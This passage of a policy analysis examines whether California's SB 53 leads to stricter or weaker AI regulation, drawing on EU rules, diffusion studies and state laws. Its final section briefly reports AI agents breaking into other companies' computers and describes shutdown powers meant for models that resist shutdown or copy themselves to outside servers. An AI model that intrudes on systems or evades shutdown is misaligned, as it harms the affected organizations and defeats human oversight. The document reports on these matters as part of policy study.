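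The Commission can change the Act's list of high-risk uses without a new law. It can add a use that falls within the eight areas the Act already lists and is at least as dangerous as the existing entries. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not reduce overall protection. Parliament or the member states' governments can block either change. The limit on removals resembles the American ban on weakening appliance standards, although "overall protection" is much harder to measure than a furnace's efficiency.

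The Act's computing threshold is adjustable too. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, counts as having "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. *Article 51* says the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms could justify lowering it, while cheaper computing could justify raising it, because more ordinary models would cross it. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The FRONTIER Act in Congress, by contrast, would let federal officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

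### Which clauses force a decision

| Clause | What happens if nobody acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's yearly recommendations | The definitions stay the same | Invites a decision |
| EU yearly reviews | The lists stay the same | Invites a decision |
| EU computing threshold | It stays at 10^25 | Mostly invites one, because the Commission judges when a change is necessary |
| Illinois audits | They begin in January 2028 | Forces opponents to seek a new law |
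| EU high-risk duties | They begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Forces opponents to seek another delay |

None of these clauses is a hammer like the one in the 1984 waste law. SB 53 would have contained one if, for example, it had set the imagined Testing Act's ban on releasing untested models to start in January 2029 unless the state had adopted a different safety standard by then. Developers that now benefit from delay would then want the state to finish a workable standard.

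The threat would be harder to sustain than it was for waste. In 1984 companies already knew how to burn or chemically treat much of what they buried, but nobody yet has a settled method for showing that a frontier model is safe. If that were still true in 2028, legislators would face the choice that Europe faced in July 2026, and they would probably postpone the ban. A hammer for AI would be more believable if its default requirement were something developers could already do, such as giving outside testers access to a model for thirty days before release.

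## Whether states copy one another upward or downward

SB 53 can lead to stricter rules even if California never amends it, because another state can copy it and add to it. Illinois did this in 2026 when it required yearly outside audits of frontier developers. But a state can also replace a stricter bill that its legislature has already passed with a copy of a milder law, which is roughly what happened in New York.

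### How policies spread between governments

Political scientists call the spread of policies from one government to another diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms:

- *Learning.* A city limits smoking in restaurants after seeing that such limits worked elsewhere and kept their political support.
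- *Economic competition.* A city holds back because it fears that smokers will eat in the next town.
- *Imitation.* A small city copies a larger one because it wants to resemble it, without checking what the policy achieved.
- *Coercion.* A higher level of government pushes a city to act or forbids it to. The tobacco industry deliberately sought state laws that stopped cities from passing stricter ones.

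New York's governor settled on much of California's wording before SB 53 had taken effect, and the Illinois legislature passed its bill five months after it did. Both states knew that such a law could pass and that some large developers would accept it, but it was too early for either to have learned whether SB 53 made anyone safer.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described another route, which he called the California effect. Vogel and Kagan explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002) that a company has to meet a large market's strict rules to sell there, and that making one product for everyone is often cheaper than making two. Once the company has paid for the stricter version, it gains if its home government imposes the same rule on its rivals. The reverse is the Delaware effect, named after the state that won the competition for company registrations by relaxing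 its corporate law.

The California effect is strongest when the strict market is large, compliance costs little compared with losing that market, and the rule applies to the product itself. A strict state can keep out a car that pollutes too much, but steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined states' overall pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California, perhaps because those costs cover far more than car exhaust.

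SB 53 mostly regulates how developers work, so by this reasoning it should spread poorly. But a frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a safety test it runs to satisfy California also covers users in Ohio. Ohio would therefore gain little from an identical law beyond the power to enforce it, and would gain more by adding a new duty, as Illinois did.

### When city smoking laws led states to act

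*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) comes closest to a statistical test of the ratchet and ceiling views. It examines whether local smoking laws made a state law more or less likely. Local laws could have a "snowball effect" by showing legislators that a policy works, and by giving restaurants in strict cities a reason to want the same rules for their competitors. Or they could act as a "pressure valve", because the people who cared most would have won at home and stopped campaigning.

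The study covered all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. Shipan and Volden examined three kinds of law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. Each year, for each kind of law a state did not yet have, they recorded whether the state adopted it, which gave them 2,256 observations. They estimated how the odds of adoption changed with the share of the state's population already living under a local law, controlling for other influences such as the strength of health and tobacco lobbies and the laws of neighboring states.

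On average, local laws had no clear effect. A pattern appeared only when the researchers accounted for how professional each legislature was, meaning how well it paid its members, how many staff it had and how long it met. The table gives their estimates of the chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year.

| Legislators' salary, in 2000 dollars | No residents under local restrictions | Half of residents under local restrictions |
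|---|---|---|
| None | 4 percent | Almost zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| $70,000 | Under 2 percent | Over 16 percent |

Legislators with little time or staff seem to have treated the problem as solved once cities acted, while full-time legislators built on what cities had done. In just over half of the states, city action did more to discourage state action than to encourage it, and in about a third the two effects roughly balanced.

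The effect of local laws also depended on the strength of health lobbies. Local laws tended to lead to state laws where health groups were among the ten most influential lobbies, and to make them less likely where health groups were not in the top twenty. When the researchers tested each kind of law separately, this result was statistically significant only for laws on cigarette sales.

In AI policy, California's position relative to Congress is similar to a city's relative to its state. Members of Congress are well paid and have large staffs, which on this evidence makes a snowball more likely. But the study counted any restriction as an adoption, from a nonsmoking section to a total ban, and it left out preemption. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, that would count as a snowball under the same method.

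Shipan and Volden assumed that one state's law could not relieve pressure on another state to pass its own, and they found that laws spread between neighbors. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent. Frontier AI may be an exception, because a duty that California imposes already gives Ohio's residents some protection.

A debate in Congress can also affect the states before any federal law passes. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* describes later research in which McCann, Shipan and Volden found that national discussions made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to act. This may be because legislators hoped that Congress would deal with the issue.

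### Car exhaust, data breaches and privacy

Three earlier California laws spread to other states, with different results.

California set the country's first car emission standards in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Vogel told Fox (2018), in *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment*, that the car industry tolerated them until New York began to discuss its own. New York's discussions prompted the industry to push for a single federal standard. In 1967 Congress gave manufacturers most of what they wanted but let California apply for waivers. Nearly all of California's politicians, including Governor Ronald Reagan, supported the exception. Senator Robert Kennedy suggested presenting it as a matter of states' rights to win over Southern Democrats.

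Other states may now choose between the federal vehicle standards and California's, according to Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025). A state that leaves the federal standards can therefore only move to stricter ones, and manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. California had received more than 100 waivers by 2018.

In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers already in effect, which covered clean cars, clean trucks and truck engines, as "rules". Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) explains that the label mattered because the Congressional Review Act lets the Senate repeal a rule by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Congress passed resolutions repealing the three waivers, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025. If the resolutions survive in court, the EPA arguably can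 never grant those waivers again, according to Nelson Mullins (2025). California and ten states that had adopted one or more of the standards sued the day Trump signed.

The EPA reclassified six more waivers in June and July 2026, according to the opinion in *California v. U.S. Env’t Prot. Agency*. In September Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the agency and called its approach "gamesmanship". The best-known example of states copying upward has depended since 1967 on an exception in federal law, and a narrow majority in Congress removed part of that exception.

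California's 2002 data breach notification law had spread to all fifty states by 2018, and Congress never overrode it. A scandal in early 2005 helped it spread. The data broker ChoicePoint had sold personal records to criminals, and at first it warned only Californians, because only California law required a warning. After people elsewhere objected, the company notified about 110,000 more. Many states passed their own laws within the next two years. These laws varied in strictness. Many let a company stay silent if it judged the breach unlikely to hurt anyone, which California did not allow, while some later laws set firm notification deadlines that California's lacked.

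Privacy law spread differently, starting with California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which let people see and delete the data that companies held on them and stop its sale. Voters strengthened it in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it. In 2021 Virginia passed a milder law, which excludes employee data, has no dedicated agency, and gives companies 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Most of the roughly twenty states with such laws followed Virginia's model, and Utah and Iowa adopted even weaker versions. The technology industry generally preferred these laws to California's. But Maryland passed a stricter law in 2024 that limits what data companies may collect, so Virginia's version did not become a ceiling everywhere.

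Most residents of these states had no comparable privacy law before, so even a weak copy gave them new rights. It was a step down only from what their legislatures might have passed without Virginia's model. New York's AI law raises the same problem of comparison.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The votes were 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. That version went beyond disclosure by forbidding developers to release a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

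Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as a substantial overhaul that closely follows California's law in many respects.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
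|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Test for a large developer | Spending on computing | Revenue | Revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Office that can make rules | No | Yes | No |

An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that New York's revised RAISE Act does not go substantively further than SB 53. That conclusion gives too little weight to the act's shorter deadline and the new office's power to make rules. But the act has no whistleblower protections and explicitly lets a developer blame someone else for the harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

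The amended Act is slightly stricter than SB 53 but much weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed. SB 53 weakened New York's law only if Hochul would otherwise have signed a stronger one. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, or negotiated a mild version of her own. But industry lobbyists did use SB 53 as their model when they asked her to weaken the bill.

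Illinois also started from California's and New York's laws but went further. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds yearly outside audits starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. Staff can report problems through a state hotline. Penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins.

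The auditors check whether a developer complies with the law, which largely means following a safety plan that the developer wrote. Illinois added the outside checking that California had dropped, but still did not set a minimum level of safety for models.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain the added duty. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported the bill while an industry trade group opposed it. A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied New York to lower its requirements to California's level.

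### Utah, Connecticut and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a former Google executive. The bill capped penalties at $1 million and passed its committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS.

On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah a memo that called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no further argument. KUER (2026) reported that, according to the bill's Senate sponsor, the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them. President Trump's own executive order had listed child safety as an exception to its plans for preemption. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside days after the memo, and that it never got a final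 vote. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing, so the White House had not stopped all AI regulation in the state.

Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026 over CCIA's objections, has 39 sections on subjects from companion chatbots to layoffs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Its provisions on frontier developers mainly protect whistleblowers and are much narrower than SB 53. Its rules on AI in hiring require disclosure but not risk assessments, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The state Senate passed stricter bills on such uses in 2024 and 2025, but Lamont opposed them and they failed in the House.

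Colorado's 2024 law applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, not to frontier models as such. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most users to assess a system's effects every year. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. That left Colorado with duties that companies could avoid in other states, and businesses there warned that they would lose investment. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with one based on notices.

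### Copying or pressure?

| State | Compared with SB 53 | Compared with the state's own earlier law or bill | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Slightly up | Down | Industry |
| Illinois | Up | No earlier frontier law | A trade group opposed it, but OpenAI supported it |
| Utah | Roughly level if it had passed | Stopped | White House |
| Connecticut | Down, on frontier models | Down, on AI in hiring | A trade group opposed it |
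| Colorado | Not comparable, because it regulated uses of AI | Down | Industry and the Justice Department |

Copying explains the wording of the New York and Illinois laws better than it explains their strictness. Both states drew on California's text, but New York weakened its rules to bring them closer to California's, while Illinois made its rules stricter than California's. OpenAI's position changed in the same direction, which suggests that what the largest developers will accept matters at least as much as which law a state copies. With only two cases, the match could also be a coincidence.

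Federal pressure has worked mainly where the White House has political influence. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, all under Democratic control, enacted their laws despite the administration's general opposition to state AI rules, while Utah's Republican leaders gave way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had also asked lawmakers in other Republican states to change AI bills. Some Republican state lawmakers objected in a joint letter, quoted by Mintz (2026), so the absence of frontier laws in Republican states does not mean nobody there wants them.

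Shipan and Volden's work suggests another possible explanation, which is how professional a state's legislature is. California, New York and Illinois have well-paid legislatures with large staffs, while Utah's regular session lasts 45 days. But professional legislatures were more likely only to build on local smoking laws, not to pass smoking laws in general. Party control fits the AI pattern just as well.

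Fiefia's plan to reintroduce his bill could help separate these explanations. Utah's legislature will be no more professional in 2027 than in 2026, so if the bill passes after the White House drops its objection, federal pressure was probably the main obstacle. If it fails without federal objection, Utah's legislators may have had doubts of their own, or may have decided that laws in California, New York and Illinois already protect their residents.

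## Whether a first law uses up political attention

A first AI law could create a political ceiling, even without preemption, by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded more. California's legislators might stop at SB 53 because they have already passed it, and Utah's might leave frontier AI alone because other states have acted. But public interest may also fade on its own, leaving the first law as the only result. In that case, refusing a weak bill in the hope of a stronger one would probably mean getting nothing.

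### Laws that reassure

The political scientist Murray Edelman thought many regulatory laws mainly calm people down. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from an interest in symbolic reassurance that a threat is under control. A company wants to know exactly what a law will let it do. Most voters can't follow the details and mainly want to know that someone is protecting them. A single law can satisfy both if its announcement reassures voters and its terms give the company what it wanted.

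The economist Arnold Kling quotes Edelman's 1964 book at length in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman thought that the groups that get substantive benefits are small, organized and well informed, while those that settle for symbolic ones are large and loosely organized. He also thought that the most publicized parts of a regulatory law tend to do the least to change who gets what.

In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) uses electricity prices as an example. If private companies raised their rates whenever they pleased, customers would protest and demand tight regulation, but few people object when a state commission approves the same increases. He wrote that pollution laws gave worried people "a sense of victory" even when it was far from clear that anyone would enforce them against powerful polluters. This can happen without anyone lying, because Edelman thought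 that the people who spread the most powerful symbols believe in them.

He expected symbolic laws to work best when people are anxious and cannot easily judge whether a policy protects them. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because people are anxious about it and few voters could judge whether a developer's safety framework protects them.

Kling used Edelman's theory to claim that Elizabeth Warren, who was then helping to set up a federal consumer finance agency, offered the public only symbolic reassurance. A reader of his post reasonably asked why, in that case, financial companies were fighting her. OpenAI likewise lobbied against SB 53, which suggests that it expected the law to have some effect. However, legislators removed the audits and the larger penalties before the bill passed, so opposition to earlier versions is weak evidence of how much substance the final law kept.

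Edelman's theory also fits the campaigners poorly. Groups such as ARI are small, organized and well informed, and they pointed out SB 53's gaps soon after it passed. If the law reassured anyone, it was more likely the wider public, whose support those groups need.

### The issue-attention cycle

Public interest might not last long enough for a second law even if the first reassured nobody. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even when it remains largely unsolved. He described a cycle with five stages:

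1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Something dramatic happens, and people believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. *Realizing the cost.* People learn that a solution would be expensive or would require sacrifices from them.
4. *Gradual decline.* Some people are discouraged, others are bored, and a newer problem takes over the headlines.
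5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs did not expect every problem to follow this path. The problems most likely to follow it harm a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold attention. AI clearly meets the second condition, because many people use it and a few companies profit greatly from it. It does not fit the third well as long as models keep breaking into other companies' computers, because those incidents attract attention.

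He also thought that the agencies and programs governments create while attention is high almost always persist after interest fades.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examines changes in the structure of the American government for evidence of the cycle. It records 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, sorted by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. In environmental policy, for example, all the activity came after 1960, and two-thirds of it after 1970.

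In defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of this activity replaced earlier organizations. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, to 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood give a reason to expect such follow-up. Once the government runs a program, nobody has to argue again that the problem is the government's business, and the program's staff and clients will defend it.

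These figures support the ratchet view less than they seem to. Reorganizing an agency doesn't necessarily strengthen any rule, and the count of activity includes abolitions. The five areas also include education, although the study's table puts education's busiest decade in the 1970s, the last period covered. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was no busier afterward. The study shows that governments usually keep working on a problem after public interest peaks, but not whether an early law makes that interest fade sooner.

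### Does a small measure reduce support for a large one?

Researchers can test this in experiments by choosing at random who hears about the small measure. In 2019 three behavioral scientists published six experiments on support for a carbon tax, set at $40 per ton in most of them. Their small measure was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. This one would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out.

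In the first experiment, some participants could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Choosing both carried no penalty, yet offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. Some later experiments instead changed which policy people considered first.

| People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
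|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70 percent | 55 percent |
| 402 online participants, told that the tax would raise many prices | 45 percent | 26 percent |
| 409 online participants, by order | 61 percent | 43 percent |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, by order | 76 percent | 59 percent |

The result was less clear when the researchers repeated the first experiment with about twice as many people. Support fell only from 72 to 63 percent, and the drop was just short of statistical significance.

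The effect occurred only when the two policies addressed the same problem. A nudge to save for retirement left support for the carbon tax at 44 percent but reduced support for expanding Social Security. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies.

In the last experiment, giving people more information removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72 percent among people who learned that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and to 73 percent among those who learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

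Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, found a similar effect for people's own behavior. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan urged households to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those who received the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*). Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes.

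Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that when the checklist had only one very easy action, support for the tax fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Werfel argues that people oppose further measures when they feel they have done enough. If he is right, a first law would do the most damage to the campaign for a stronger one when people overrate it, and little when everyone considers it trivial.

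Werfel's checklist is more like voluntary action by AI companies than like SB 53. The White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised to police themselves, could therefore do more than a state law to persuade people that the government doesn't need to act.

### Evidence that early measures build support

Other research suggests the opposite. Montfort et al. (2023) surveyed Swiss voters shortly before a June 2021 referendum on a stricter climate law. They asked voters to choose between policy packages with randomly varied details, and also asked about existing policies. Voters who thought earlier climate measures had brought benefits were more willing to accept higher carbon prices. This link was particularly strong among conservatives and people who did not consider climate change pressing.

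The researchers could not assign people's opinions of earlier policies at random, so people who already liked climate policy may have rated those earlier policies more highly. Swiss voters also narrowly rejected the law.

The Swiss result and the American experiments seem to have opposite implications for campaigners. In the experiments, support for the tax recovered when people learned that the small measure was weak, whereas Swiss voters were more supportive when they thought earlier measures had worked. Both findings could be right if people accept a further step only when they believe the first one did some good but left most of the problem unsolved. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. Following this advice, SB 53's supporters would publicize what the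 law has revealed and say plainly that it sets no safety standard.

But the Swiss measures included benefits that voters could see, such as charging stations for electric cars. SB 53 gives them nothing comparable.

### From citizens to legislators

Legislators might be less vulnerable than survey participants because they have staff to tell them what a law leaves out, but the experiment with policy graduates gives some reason to doubt this. More than half of the graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, and offering the nudge first significantly reduced the graduates' support for both the carbon tax and the larger Social Security program.

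The choices in these experiments were hypothetical and took a few minutes. A real legislator has to consider lobbyists, party leaders and the next election, and can return to a subject after a year of bad news. None of the experiments measured whether the effect lasted, and none involved a law already in force. Shipan and Volden's smoking study is more relevant because it followed real legislatures, and it gives little reason to expect this effect in a legislature as professional as California's.

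Unlike voters, legislators are also limited by how many bills their committees can hear. A first law could use up a subject's turn on the agenda even if every member knew the law was weak. But a member who has helped pass one AI law has the expertise and allies for another, and may want credit for both.

### Children's online privacy since 1998

In June 1998 the FTC reported that 89 percent of the children's websites it surveyed collected personal information from children, and that fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. Four months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law requires a company that runs a website for children under 13, or knows that a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. It also lets parents see the information and have it deleted.

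COPPA went well beyond disclosure, but it left out teenagers. Edward Markey, who sponsored the House version, later said that the age cutoff of 13 was too low but was the best he could get. Many companies responded by banning children under 13 in their terms of service and treating everyone else much like adults.

Congress did little more about children's privacy in the following decade. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a general online privacy law that would also protect adults. Congress did not pass one, and the agency's next chairman dropped the request in 2001.

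The FTC itself had the power to make rules under COPPA, and it used that power to tighten the law twice.

| Rule takes effect | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2000 | First rule |
| 2013 | Personal information now includes location, photos, recordings and the identifiers that track users across websites |
| 2025 | Companies need separate consent for most sharing of children's data with others, such as advertisers; fingerprints and other biometric data count as personal information; companies may not keep data indefinitely |

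Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the latest changes. The FTC could add new kinds of data because COPPA lets it decide which other identifiers count as personal information. It could not extend the law's protections to teenagers because Congress had written the age limit into the statute. New York's AI office will similarly be able to fill in details that its statute leaves open, but not change what the statute fixes.

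In 2011 Markey and a Republican colleague, Joe Barton, proposed a law to cover younger teenagers, and Markey kept reintroducing the proposal after he moved to the Senate. In July 2024 the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3, as part of a package with a broader bill on children's online safety. The House never voted on the package. By the end of 2025, 27 years after COPPA, Congress had still not extended it to teenagers.

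The quiet decade after 1998 fits the idea that a first law uses up attention, although the terrorist attacks of 2001 would have pushed privacy down the agenda anyway. The years since 2011 fit it badly, because sponsors kept bringing bills back and nearly every senator agreed that the existing law was not enough. House Republican leaders objected mainly to the broader safety bill, which they thought could restrict free speech. Ordinary deadlock can therefore keep a first law as the limit for decades, even when many politicians want to go further.

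COPPA limited later regulation legally as well as politically, because it overrides state rules that are "inconsistent" with it. But Congress was always free to amend the law.

### How to recognize exhaustion in AI law

Exhaustion would leave three kinds of public evidence, each of which could also have another cause.

| Sign | Where to look | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bills | Bills in each two-year session that would put new duties on frontier developers | Legislators are waiting for Congress |
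| Lost sponsors | Members who voted for SB 53 but will not sponsor or support a stricter bill | Members leave, as Wiener did when he won a seat in Congress |
| Officials calling the first law sufficient | Veto messages, committee analyses and floor speeches | Officials dislike the new bill for other reasons and want a polite excuse |

A count of AI bills meant to measure interest in catastrophic risk should leave out those on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring, because a legislature could pass more AI laws every year while losing interest in that risk.

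Comparing states would help separate a law's effect from a general loss of interest. If frontier AI bills became rarer in California, New York and Illinois but not in states without such laws, the first laws would be a plausible cause. If they became rarer everywhere, the public had probably lost interest. Officials' explanations are better evidence than bill counts, since officials can say directly that a stricter bill failed because of the existing law.

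California's activity in 2026 shows that SB 53 had not exhausted political interest in AI regulation there within fourteen months. But alarming incidents that year may have helped sustain that interest, so a year without any would be a harder test.

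## California's return to frontier AI in 2026 and what caused it

In November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed powers that in some respects exceeded those in a bill he had vetoed in 2024, which was stricter than SB 53. If SB 53 had used up political interest in AI safety, that would have shown first in California. His proposal is the most direct evidence so far on whether a modest AI law leads to a stricter one, but it is hard to interpret because AI models broke into other organizations' computers the same year.

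### From the veto to the November report

Senator Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the bill's digest on Legiplex, a legislative database.

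Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He commissioned the expert study behind SB 53 when he issued the veto, according to Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025). He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

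OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar break-ins within days. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), Newsom ordered two state agencies on September 18 to recommend new safety laws by mid-November. He asked about a "kill switch" for dangerous models but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Newsom released the agencies' 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

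### What the November report proposes

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Developer writes its own plan, but may not release an unreasonably dangerous model | Developer writes its own plan and must follow it | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Continuing assessment by state-licensed verifiers |
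| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No rule | Developer must show that it can, and the state can order it to |
| AI that builds AI | No rule | No specific rule | Developer discloses the computing power it uses for this, and the state can impose a cap |
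| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly safety staff | Adds contractors and former employees |

The proposals are closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 on audits and shutdowns. They differ most from both bills in having the state decide what counts as safe enough. The state's standards would apply during training and development as well as after release. The licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests, have enough access to the models to run them, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke a verifier's license for lack of independence or expertise.

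Accounts differ on who would have to comply. The Governor of California says the standards would bind "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties on major developers of advanced models, so it is unclear whether startups would be covered.

The emergency power would work in four steps:

1. A developer that loses control of a model has to contain it first, using a plan prepared with its cloud providers. The plan would cover stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access.
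2. If the developer cannot or will not do this, and there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, the state can order a halt. It must use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.
3. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
4. The state lifts the order when the danger has passed, and the Office of Emergency Services investigates what went wrong.

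Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The report acknowledges, according to the same article, that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable. A shutdown order would therefore work best on a model still kept on its developer's own systems, like OpenAI's unreleased model in the July attack.

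The proposal on AI that builds its successors is milder than some of its supporters suggested. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that the report includes a ban. But *Newsom*, a page from AI Special Session's campaign for an immediate limit, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state would have the power to impose a cap but would use it only once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe.

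### Drafts and pledges, but no law

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. California's two-year session ended on November 30, and every unfinished bill died. Legislators could not introduce new bills until December 7, when they were due to meet for about two hours before leaving until January 4, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). So in early December, nobody had yet filed a bill based on the report.

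Newsom said four lawmakers had written bills drawing on the recommendations, CalMatters reported on December 2. He did not name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed state safety standards with mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. Newsom also planned an executive order to let agencies start preparing for laws that had not yet passed.

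Newsom had wanted the legislature to act within 30 days, before he left office. Waiting for the new administration would mean a delay of "five, six months", he said in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The delay could be longer, because a California law usually takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). An ordinary bill passed in the summer of 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

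The next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on January 4. He called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a list that does not include a limit on AI that builds AI.

Leading developers have responded favorably so far. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. On November 30 Amodei published his own outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes its safety tests, backed by government power to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would go further than California's reserve power. In August, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he wanted a national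 law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

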